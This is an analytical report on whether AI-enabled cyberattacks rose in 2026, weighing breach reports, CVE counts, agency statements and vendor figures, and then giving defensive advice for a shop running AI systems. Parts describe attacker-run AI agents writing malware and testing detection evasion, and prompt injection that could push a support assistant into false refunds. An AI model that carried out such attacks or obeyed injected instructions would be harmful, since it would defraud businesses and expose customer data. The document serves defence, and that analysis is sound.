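The evidence for all of these claims is incomplete. It is best for the total number of attacks, because some governments require companies to report break-ins whether or not anyone knows how the attacker worked.

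### Breach reports in Japan and South Korea

Japan requires companies to report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published monthly figures for leaks through unauthorised access in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Leaks known to affect over 100,000 people |
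|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 10 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 8 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 5 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 17 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 45 |

The daily rate in early October was about five times September's. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives 1,256 reports for the previous financial year, or about 105 a month, so even the spring figures were fairly high.

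Reports can rise faster than attacks, because a company that handles data for a client and the client may both report the same break-in. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an extreme case. On 13 November, an attack on KARTE, a service that Plaid runs for other businesses, led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than the 2,094 the regulator received from April to mid-October. Breaches at such suppliers rose from fewer than ten a month until the summer to 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds, according to a survey by MM Research Institute.

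Publicity may also have raised the October figure. According to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026), on 6 October a minister warned the public about leaks, and on 9 October the government sent businesses a warning. Some companies probably then checked their systems and found older break-ins. But more reporting of trivial leaks can't explain the whole increase, because the daily rate of leaks affecting more than 100,000 people also rose about fivefold.

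The count leaves out banks and telecoms companies, which report to other agencies, so it would not include the ARTEX attacks on Japanese financial institutions. The regulator's other headline figure, 260 million people affected since April, is a poor measure of the number of attacks. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) explains that the figure counts many people more than once, and that six of the leaks affected more than ten million people each.

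South Korea's reports of personal data leaks have also more than doubled. Yoo (2026), in *올해 개인정보 유출신고, 작년 건수 2배 넘어*, writes that the Korean privacy regulator received 1,019 reports from January to October 2026, compared with 447 in all of 2025. At that pace the full year would bring about 1,220, or 2.7 times as many. But the reports cover leaks from any cause, not only attacks. The public sector filed 271 of them, and the most common cause there was staff mishandling personal data, for example by sending documents to the wrong person or posting the data on a public page. Private organisations filed the other 748, and weaknesses in systems exposed to the internet were a major cause. Those 748 reports alone are two-thirds more than all the reports filed in 2025.

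Break-ins therefore very likely rose in both countries in 2026, though by less than the raw reports suggest. Evidence from other countries is more limited. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* gives a British count that averages 40 a month in early 2026, but no figure for the same months of 2025. Trends also differ by type of attack. In Cloudflare's data, crude floods of traffic tripled in a year, while request floods stayed roughly flat during 2026.

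### Twice as many known flaws

The number of known software flaws (CVEs) has grown faster than most forecasts predicted. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. VulnCheck credits Anthropic's Glasswing programme, which uses the company's models to look for flaws, with 442 CVEs, or about 0.5% of the year's total. The rest came from many researchers and companies.

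More CVEs don't necessarily mean more danger, because many of the flaws were in the software before anyone found them. Finding a flaw lets the developer fix it, but attackers can then look for it on machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) gives the example of a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway for companies' mobile devices, which attackers exploited within 24 hours of someone publishing working attack code.

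VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of known flaws and that this share has stayed steady. Since the total number of known flaws has doubled, a steady share means that the number exploited has doubled too. Applied to CVE.ICU's figures, 1.4% gives about 670 exploited flaws for 2025 and 1,370 for 2026, with more than six weeks of the year left.

Google uses a much narrower count and finds a somewhat smaller rise. It recorded an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). That is an increase of 71%, although the article's subheading gives the increase as almost 100%. Zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available, rose only from eight a month to 11. If the larger figures include the zero-days, the number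 of other exploited flaws rose from 2.5 a month to seven. That would fit attackers using AI to turn public information about a flaw into a working attack, but the monthly numbers are small.

In July, news reports based on VulnCheck's research had been more reassuring. The Next Web wrote that exploitation had not followed discovery, and *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that AI was helping researchers more than attackers. The 1% is a share, so the number of exploited flaws could still have risen. July was also early to judge, because attackers need time to use a new flaw and the American database of flaws had 45,207 entries for the year by 27 July, fewer than half of CVE.ICU's total in mid-November.

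Counts of exploited flaws don't measure the number of attacks, because each flaw is counted once no matter how many companies it affects. Counts of public attack code are even less useful, because AI has made it easy to publish something that only looks like an attack. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), VulnCheck reports reviewing more than 17,800 samples and write-ups by mid-August, a pace that would put the 2026 total about 40% above 2025's. The usual reason its researchers rejected a GitHub project was that it contained no attack code.

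### Two British statements, three weeks apart

Britain's NCSC published its annual review on 3 November. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of known flaws. But the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. On 24 November the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

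The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) is the AI chapter of the review, which covers the year to 31 August, before the rise began. The statements also concern different things. An agent that tries default passwords on every system it can find doesn't need a newly discovered flaw, so many such attacks could occur without changing the exploitation figures.

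The NCSC had good sources for the later statement, since Martin quotes it as saying that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. But it published no number, so nobody can tell whether its "marked rise" was about as large as Japan's or much smaller.

### The incident ledger

The *AI Hacking Incidents* database is the closest thing to a running count of AI-enabled attacks. It lists 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 201, or about 2.5 times the 2025 figure.

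Each entry is one operation, however many victims it had. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 are for the state-linked groups that Microsoft and OpenAI announced together that February. At least ten others involve faked voices or faces, and most of those were attempts at fraud rather than break-ins. The database also includes some thefts of AI access, such as the case for which Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking. A count limited to AI-enabled break-ins would be much smaller.

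The database grades 146 of its 289 entries, about half, as confirmed, meaning that the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says the attacker used AI and has direct evidence, such as recovered prompts. For another 110, a credible investigator inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code. The remaining 33 are only suspected. Only 57 entries, about a fifth of the total, have reports from two or more independent publishers, so most entries depend on one organisation's account.

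Weaker evidence doesn't seem to explain the growth, though. The share of entries that were confirmed barely changed, from 14 of 27 (52%) in 2024 to 131 of 257 (51%) in 2025 and 2026 together. If the compilers had added many doubtful cases in the later years, that share would have fallen.

Greater attention could explain some of the growth, because the database counts published reports. Anthropic's August and November 2025 reports gave other companies a reason to look for AI in their own cases and publish what they found. But investigators often publish months after an attack, so the figure for 2026 will probably keep growing after the year ends. The database is good evidence that AI-enabled attacks have increased, but the figure of 2.5 is at best a rough guide to how much.

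### The security companies' percentages

CrowdStrike and IBM published higher figures for 2025, and many news outlets repeated them. ITPro reports CrowdStrike's, and City AM's *Cyberattacks jump as AI targets weak security, says IBM* reports IBM's.

| Figure | What it measures | Number of attacks behind it |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike: up 89% | AI-enabled attacks, or the use of AI by state-sponsored hackers | Not given |
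| CrowdStrike: 29 minutes | Average time an intruder takes to move from the first machine to another | Not given |
| IBM: up 44% | Attacks that began by breaking into an internet-facing system | Not given |

ITPro describes the 89% figure in two different ways, and the difference matters because state-sponsored hackers are a small part of the total. Without a starting number, the figure could also mean a rise from 9 cases to 17 or from 9,000 to 17,000.

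CrowdStrike reports an average breakout time of 29 minutes, which it says is 65% faster than in 2024. The 2024 average must therefore have been about 48 minutes, so the time fell by about 40%. This helps a company plan how quickly its staff must respond, but attackers could become faster without becoming more numerous. They could also become faster without AI, for instance by logging in with an administrator's stolen password.

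IBM's 44% rise covers only attacks that started at internet-facing systems, so it doesn't show that the total number of attacks rose. For example, if IBM had investigated 1,000 attacks in each year, and the number starting at internet-facing systems had grown from 278 to 400, that would be a 44% rise with no change in the total. City AM reports that the increase was largely due to missing login checks and attackers' use of AI, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

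Both companies sell protection against these attacks, so they have a commercial reason to headline some statistics over others. In the two articles, a CrowdStrike executive says that security teams must operate faster, and an IBM executive recommends AI agents for detecting threats. The figures may still be accurate, and few other organizations see as many break-ins.

Other industry reports from 2026, several of them summarised by Sophos, describe a more modest effect. Google's Mandiant found that email phishing was the way in for only 6% of the intrusions it investigated, while voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones the victim, rose to 11%. Forecasters had initially expected chatbots to help most with written phishing. The 6% is a share of successful break-ins, so phishing emails may still have become more common while filters caught more of them. The security company GuidePoint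 thought fears of fully autonomous ransomware gangs were overstated. Recorded Future, which tracks threats for other companies, placed most of the AI malware it had seen at the three lowest levels of its scale, which run from experimenting to optimising.

A count of attacks can include something that was never an attack. According to Sophos, for example, Verizon's annual report on data breaches discussed PromptLock, which the security company ESET had discovered in August 2025 and described as AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock later turned out to be most likely an academic experiment.

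### Attacks that hide their use of AI

The more common mistake is probably to miss an attacker's use of AI. In May 2026 Sophos found about a dozen AI agents running on a stray device inside a customer's network, writing malware and testing it against security products. They produced nearly 80 modules and tried more than 70 ways of avoiding detection, including some from published research. The person running them later used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware.

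Sophos found no AI in the finished malware. Someone investigating the ransomware on a victim's machine would have seen a capable program, with no particular reason to suspect that AI had helped write it. Sophos knew only because the attacker had left the whole development environment on a device that Sophos staff could examine, which the company says is unusual.

Counts of AI-enabled attacks are therefore too low, but their growth rates could be wrong in either direction. If investigators miss the same share of these attacks every year, the growth rate is still correct. If they get better at spotting AI, the count rises faster than the attacks do. Investigators have probably improved since 2025, because they now know what to look for and because careless ARTEX users leave the tool's name in their traffic. If attackers hide their use of AI more carefully, that would make the count rise more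 slowly than the attacks.

Investigators can also attribute an attack to AI when none was used. Fast, repetitive attacks are a sign of automation but not necessarily of AI, since criminals ran automated scanners long before ChatGPT. This mistake is more likely when people expect attackers to use AI.

### Whether AI caused the rise

Even a perfect count of AI-enabled attacks wouldn't show that AI had caused more attacks, because criminals who used to work by hand might have switched to AI. If a country has 200 break-ins a month and the number carried out with AI's help rises from 20 to 160, the monthly total could still be 200.

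| | Before | After, if AI adds new attacks | After, if AI mostly replaces manual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 20 | 160 | 160 |
| Without AI | 180 | 180 | 50 |
| All break-ins | 200 | 340 | 210 |

AI-enabled attacks grow eightfold in both cases, but the total rises by 70% in one and by 5% in the other. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to know how many attackers did not use AI, which is hard because AI use often leaves no trace. The ransomware attacker in Sophos's case may well have attacked somebody anyway, but later and with fewer tools.

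The best evidence that AI has increased the number of attacks comes from Japan. On 26 October, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office described intruders who methodically examined public web systems, broke in wherever they found an opening, searched for databases and copied personal data fairly quickly. ScanNetSecurity reports that the office considered the intruders highly likely to have used AI to study their targets and break in. Agents followed the same pattern in the known ARTEX attacks.

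The same office found several cases in which companies lacked basic protections (Umebayashi, 2026, *政府、相次ぐ情報漏えいで事業者に注意喚起 「基本的な対策が不十分」な事例を複数確認*). Companies had presumably been making these mistakes for years, so poor security alone can't explain why reports rose fivefold within weeks. The most obvious candidate for what changed is the arrival of AI agents that can cheaply check every system for weaknesses.

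The timing fits only partly. ARTEX consoles multiplied in October, when Japan's reports jumped, but the reports had been climbing since June, before ARTEX was available. Break-ins at suppliers, extra reports after the government's warnings, or one busy group with a good method could also explain part of the jump. The National Cybersecurity Office's judgement is about how the attackers probably worked, and it doesn't include the number of cases in which investigators found evidence of AI.

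AI probably contributed substantially to the rise in autumn 2026, since Japanese, British and American agencies all describe the same kind of attack in the same months. But the agencies may have influenced one another, and none has estimated how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by examining a random sample of breaches each month for signs of an AI agent and publishing the results, including the cases where it found none.

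### The NCSC's outlook to 2028

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume" of cyberattacks over the next two years. That period ended before the increases in Japan and Britain. Attackers had begun to use AI by then, but no count shows whether it had raised the total number of attacks. In May 2025 the agency forecast more frequent and more intense attacks by 2027, and that forecast already looks correct.

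The NCSC's newest forecasts run to 2028. Martin reports that in its annual review the NCSC calls it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by then, and expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their operations. A single attack would fulfil the ransomware forecast, and one may already have happened unnoticed if "AI-powered" covers malware developed with AI. Malware that queries a model while it runs would be easier to recognise.

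Earlier in 2026, Horne gave a broader warning. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the NCSC's assessment that attackers will likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale. By November the agency was describing agents that exploited familiar weaknesses in several sectors, so 2028 may have been too late an estimate.

The NCSC still expects defenders to keep the underlying advantage, because they control their own systems and can monitor and change them. It says they will have to invest to use that advantage.

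## What companies that deploy AI need to do, and what it costs them

How much a company should spend on defence depends partly on what a break-in would cost it. IBM publishes a yearly estimate, for which the Ponemon Institute, a research company, interviews organisations that have had a data breach. IBM (2026) covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The average breach cost $4.99 million, 12% more than the year before.

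About 21% of these organisations, or 126, reported a security incident involving an AI model or application, compared with 13% in IBM (2025). Every organisation in the study had already had some kind of breach, so the 21% does not measure the risk for companies in general. Ponemon also draws a new sample each year, and more companies now have AI systems to attack, either of which could explain some of the increase.

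IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI incident lacked proper access controls for AI, such as a second check at login. This figure is hard to interpret on its own, because many organisations without an incident lacked them too. Only 40% of the whole sample used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures measured the same thing, about 10 of the 241 organisations with controls had an AI incident (4%), compared with 116 of the 361 without them (32%). But the 92% may be based on a stricter definition of access controls, and people are more likely to call a control inadequate after it has failed.

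Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) gives the average cost of several types of AI incident.

| Type of incident | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Model inversion (working out private training data from a model's answers) | $6.07 million |
| Prompt injection | $5.89 million |
| Badly configured cloud systems that run AI | $5.25 million |
| Malicious models | $4.94 million |
| Model evasion (inputs designed to make a model misjudge them) | $4.72 million |
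| Compromised connected applications, APIs or plug-ins | $4.37 million |

The two most common types were compromised connections and badly configured cloud systems, at 27% each, or about 34 organisations. The average for prompt injection is therefore probably based on fewer than 34 cases. If there were 20, a single $30 million breach would raise the average from $4.6 million to $5.9 million. The interviews are confidential, so nobody outside the study can check what the victims meant by prompt injection. There is still no publicly confirmed theft like the one EchoLeak made possible.

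Emerging Europe also points out that Ponemon estimated the costs from interviews rather than from companies' accounts, and did not choose the sample at random. It adds that IBM sells several of the products that the findings favour. The averages are useful for comparing large organisations, but a small business would be wrong to budget for a $5 million loss.

Unapproved AI tools, often called shadow AI, played a part in security incidents at 43% of the organisations, up from 20%. Breaches involving them cost $5.39 million on average. Some of these incidents involve no attacker, such as when an employee pastes customer records into a chatbot. A policy alone won't identify these employees, but companies can find them by checking login records and expense claims for AI subscriptions. Only 29% of the organisations regularly checked for unapproved AI.

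### One company with three AI systems

Suppose the online shop from earlier has its support assistant, a coding assistant for its programmers and a model it runs on its own server. The table lists the most likely serious attack on each. These choices are partly guesses, because counts of attacks rarely separate AI products by type.

| System | Likeliest attack | Main control | What remains exposed |
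|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | A message persuades it to pay a false refund | Limits in the payment software, and a person who approves large refunds | Small false refunds, and any data the assistant can read |
| Coding assistant | A malicious package steals keys from a programmer's computer | Checked packages, and short-lived tokens with few permissions | Source code, and tokens that a thief uses immediately |
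| Model server | A stranger finds it and uses it | A login, and no direct access from the internet | Stolen employee passwords, and flaws in the login software |

The support assistant should be able to refund only the logged-in customer's own orders. The shop has to enforce this limit in its payment software, because prompt injection can override an instruction to the model. The FBI's notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), goes further and advises companies to prevent any internal system that reads untrusted material from making payments or changing records without human validation.

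Following this advice strictly could take a lot of staff time. If the shop gets 1,000 refund requests a day and each takes two minutes to check, approval takes 33 staff hours a day. Checking only refunds above $50 would take a little over three hours if those are a tenth of the total. The shop would lose some money to small frauds, but limiting refunds to one per paid order would keep the losses down. Staff who approve hundreds of requests a day may also stop reading them, so asking for fewer approvals could make each one more useful.

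The coding assistant needs outside packages and some access to the shop's code, but it rarely needs the keys to the live payment system. Pinning package versions and waiting a few days before updating would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases. Britain's NCSC also recommends running agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that controls what they can reach. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the agency prefers a disconnected environment for especially risky work, with the necessary tools downloaded in advance.

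Short-lived tokens limit the damage if a thief gets in. After LiteLLM's October compromise, thieves were testing stolen Amazon logins about four and a half hours after the malicious upload. A one-hour token stolen from one of the first victims would probably have expired by then. But the bot in the Stony Brook test tried a key within eight seconds, which no practical expiry time would prevent. Malware that stays on the computer can also steal the next token, so a token's permissions matter as much as its lifetime.

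The shop can put a login in front of Ollama, its model server, and block connections from outside. This is cheap and stops most of the strangers that honeypots record. The shop still has to install updates, because an attacker with an employee's stolen password could reach the same flaws.

All three systems need logs. A useful record of an agent's action shows what the agent had read, which tool it used, whose permissions it had and who approved the action. The shop should store the log where the agent can't change it. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide for companies, recommends keeping login and administrative records for at least 90 days. That may be too short, because organisations in IBM's study took an average of 247 days to find and contain a breach, by which time a 90-day log might no longer show how the intruder got in. But keeping records of conversations for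 longer means storing more customer data that someone could steal.

The NCSC and its partners in the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand have also published joint guidance on agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the agencies warn against giving agents too much access and about agents acting faster than people can review. They advise companies to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks, according to the NCSC's summary, which New Business reprinted. The NCSC also wants companies to name the people responsible for an agent before connecting it to real systems, Greenberg reports. By this standard, the shop should have its assistant answer questions about orders for some time before letting it send money.

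### What a spending cap can do

A spending cap can limit a company's losses from LLMjacking, the theft of paid AI access, even if the company doesn't know that a thief has its key. If a thief ran up charges on the shop's key at $125,000 an hour, the upper estimate from the Jet Night case, eight unnoticed hours would cost $1 million. With an enforced cap of $5,000 a day, the provider would refuse further requests once charges reached that limit, in less than two and a half minutes.

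| Protection | Cost after eight hours | Effect on the shop's customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | The assistant keeps working |
| Alert at $5,000 that nobody reads | $1,000,000 | The assistant keeps working |
| Alert at $5,000, and staff cancel the key 30 minutes later | $67,500 | The assistant stops until staff install a new key |
| Enforced cap of $5,000 a day | $5,000 | The assistant stops until the next day or until staff step in |

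The table is for a theft whose eight hours all fall on the same day. If the theft runs past midnight, the thief can spend another $5,000. The provider can also enforce a cap only on charges it has recorded. If charges take ten minutes to appear, the thief could spend about $21,000 more before the provider stops the key.

The value of a spending alert depends on how quickly someone acts on it, because the alert itself does not stop the spending. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) reports a case from CrowdStrike in which nearly 200,000 requests arrived in two minutes. At 30 cents each, the lower rate in Sysdig's 2024 burst, they would have cost about $60,000. The real bill could have been far lower if many of the requests were short tests, but few companies could have responded to an alert within two minutes.

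A cap can also stop legitimate use. If the shop normally spends $2,000 a day, it stays well under a $5,000 cap. But on a sale day when spending would otherwise triple to $6,000, with customers arriving at a steady rate, the assistant would stop at 8 p.m. Someone could also use up the budget deliberately by asking long questions, so the shop needs a limit for each customer as well.

Separate caps reduce this problem. The shop could allow $3,500 a day for customer support, $1,200 for programming and $300 for testing. A thief with the testing key could then spend only $300 a day and wouldn't affect customers. Staff would still have to watch the totals, because $300 a day for a year would cost the shop almost $110,000. They should also use separate accounts for running the model and raising the cap. Unit 42 found thieves removing spending limits after taking over accounts with enough privileges.

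### Official advice in November and December 2026

The NCSC's advice of 24 November focuses on ordinary security, because attackers' AI agents exploit familiar weaknesses. According to Martin, the NCSC warns that agents can find within minutes an old key or an open API that people might have overlooked for years. The NCSC also lists five tools besides ARTEX that attackers can use in the same way, so a company that searches its records only for "artex" could miss most of them.

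On 1 December the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies. The same day, the FBI started Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend against fast, AI-driven intrusions (Otto, 2026, *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*).

The FBI also advises companies to first fix weaknesses that lie on a route to important systems, and to use automated tests to find such routes before an attacker does. Many companies work through a list of flaws in order of severity, but an agent can combine several flaws that might each rank low on the list. For example, an old test page might reveal a username, the account might still have its default password, and a file that the account can read might contain an administrator's key.

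The Countershift guide suggests starting with one essential service and two protections the company already has. A shop could choose its customer website, then test its limit on repeated requests and its ability to end a user's session. After each test, someone repeats an everyday task, such as paying a bill, to check that the service still works. The tests can reveal unexpected gaps, such as an intruder's existing session staying open after the company blocks new logins to the account.

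The guide also recommends that a company scan its own internet addresses from outside and compare the results with its list of systems. CISA provides such scans free to US government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. An ordinary shop wouldn't qualify, but it could pay someone else to do the same check.

### Whether good practice is enough

According to Martin, the NCSC says that "nearly everything" it has seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice". This is believable for the attacks it describes, which used default passwords, published keys and services without logins. But a company that follows most of the advice may still be unsafe.

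Suppose a company has 200 systems and accounts and has secured 99% of them, leaving two weak. A human attacker with time to try 20 at random would have about a 19% chance of finding at least one weak one. An AI agent that tries all 200 will find both. Mistakes that attackers used to miss now matter much more, even though the company's security hasn't changed. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, made a similar point in November about weaknesses that companies have "tolerated for far too long".

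Acting quickly enough is a harder part of good practice. The FBI guide cites one security firm's finding that attackers begin scanning for a new flaw 15 minutes after its announcement. In the fastest quarter of the break-ins the firm investigated in 2025, attackers took data within 72 minutes. A small company whose only IT worker is on duty 40 hours a week has no IT cover 76% of the time. If a developer announces a flaw on Friday at 5 p.m., the company may not install the fix until Monday at 9 a.m., 64 hours later. The first recorded attempt to exploit LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw came 36 hours after the public warning.

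The number of fixes makes this worse. Martin reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month in 2026. Earlier in the year, the NCSC warned organisations in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) to get ready for a large number of fixes to old software. A small company can't assess them all, but it can set ordinary programs to update automatically, remove systems it no longer uses, and pay a larger firm to run its email and website. Relying on that firm creates the supplier risk that the Drift customers faced, though for most small companies this is probably still safer than running neglected servers.

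Installing updates quickly doesn't help against a flaw with no fix, and Google counted about 11 such flaws under attack each month in 2026. A company can still limit the harm by keeping systems separate and permissions narrow. The NCSC's statement is therefore best read as describing attacks in autumn 2026.

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had given a similar warning before the autumn attacks. In an open letter on 27 August 2026, they and other signatories, more than 100 in total, said there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). Some of them sell both the models that could be misused and products for defending against them, so they had something to gain from the warning. But the NCSC later dated its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks to September, so companies with easily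 found weaknesses were already running out of time to fix them.

Companies can use AI for defence too. In IBM's study, breaches cost organisations that used AI and automation extensively for security $4 million on average, compared with $5.93 million for those that used none. The tools may not account for all of this difference, which IBM calls a saving, because organisations that can afford them may also have better staff and backups. The NCSC's David Chismon thinks fully autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

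### Automatic responses and the outages they cause

The FBI recommends automating basic responses, such as cancelling stolen passwords and disconnecting affected machines, and having staff review them afterwards. An attack can be over in a single night, before a manager knows about it. However, an automatic system will sometimes mistake an employee for an intruder.

The damage from false alarms depends mostly on how much the response shuts down. Suppose a rule gives two false alarms a week, or 104 a year. If each one locks an employee out for 20 minutes, the company loses about 35 hours of work a year, which is a small loss if the rule stops a serious break-in. If each one closes the whole shop for an hour and costs $10,000 in sales, the company loses more than $1 million a year. Closing the shop might still be right during a confirmed theft, but a person should usually make that decision.

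The Countershift guide similarly advises companies to begin with narrow protections that they can easily reverse. Someone with authority over the service should write down in advance when to take it offline, and name a substitute who can decide if they can't be reached. For some industrial systems, a full stop is more dangerous than running with restricted access.

The October attack on the European Commission disrupted payroll and other staff systems for more than ten days. Disconnecting services as a precaution may have prevented greater harm, but an organisation also needs a plan for paying its staff while its payroll system is off.

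### Who is responsible when several companies are involved

Suppose a supplier publishes a malicious version of the shop's AI gateway. That version steals the shop's keys, and the thieves use them to run up a bill with the AI provider and copy customer records. All three companies had a chance to limit the damage, because the supplier released the malicious version, the shop installed it, and the provider accepted the stolen key.

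| | What it can control | What it may have to do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | The model, its servers, spending caps and unusual use of accounts | Block the key, fix its own systems and decide whether to cancel the charges |
| Shop | Permissions, keys, installed software and human approval | Replace the keys, pay the bill and inform regulators and customers |
| Supplier | Its code, its release process and any tokens it holds for customers | Withdraw the malicious version, warn customers and report the incident |

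The contracts between them largely decide who pays. Customers of large providers often have to accept standard terms, and Unit 42 found that victims of LLMjacking had little chance of getting their money back. The shop may be able to claim against the supplier, but a small supplier might not be able to cover the losses of thousands of customers.

Only the company that runs a system can fix some problems. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak on its own servers without customers doing anything. In the Drift thefts, Salesloft and Salesforce could cancel the stolen tokens, but customers had to replace any passwords the thieves had found in their records. The FBI guide advises companies to ask each provider what it blocks automatically, what it only reports and what it won't do without permission. They should ask before an attack, while there is still time to change the contract.

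### Security and reporting duties in the European Union

A company that buys AI from a supplier still has its own legal duties. If thieves take personal data from a shop's AI assistant, the shop is normally responsible under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, because it decided why and how to use the data. A supplier that handles the data for the shop must tell the shop about the breach.

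| EU law | Duties already in force | Later duties |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Protect personal data; report most breaches to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of them | None relevant here |
| NIS2, on the security of important organisations | Manage security risks, including those from suppliers; send a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 | Depends on each country's own law |
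| Cyber Resilience Act, on software and connected devices | Since 11 September 2026, makers report severe incidents and flaws under active attack, with a first warning within 24 hours | Most security requirements for products, from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act | Since 2 August 2026, tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | High-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

NIS2 mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing. It can apply to a large online marketplace, but usually not to a shop that sells only its own goods. The Cyber Resilience Act places its main duties on companies that make products, so it is more likely to affect the shop's software suppliers than the shop itself.

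An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed some of the AI Act's rules. Emerging Europe reports that it moved the rules for one group of high-risk systems, which includes many used in hiring, to December 2027. It moved the rules for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices to August 2028. The postponed rules include the Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate security and incident-reporting duties since August 2025.

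An ordinary support assistant probably isn't high-risk, but the Act still requires its provider to make sure customers are told they are talking to AI. The shop itself can be the provider if it built the assistant and runs it under its own name, even if another company supplies the model.

A single attack can require several reports with different deadlines. When an attack on the Japanese service KARTE led to breaches at about 2,200 of its business customers, each customer had to find out what it had lost. A European company in that position would have 72 hours to tell its privacy regulator, but it might need the supplier's logs to learn whose data was stolen. A contract requiring the supplier to hand over those logs within a day would help the company more than a general promise of good security.
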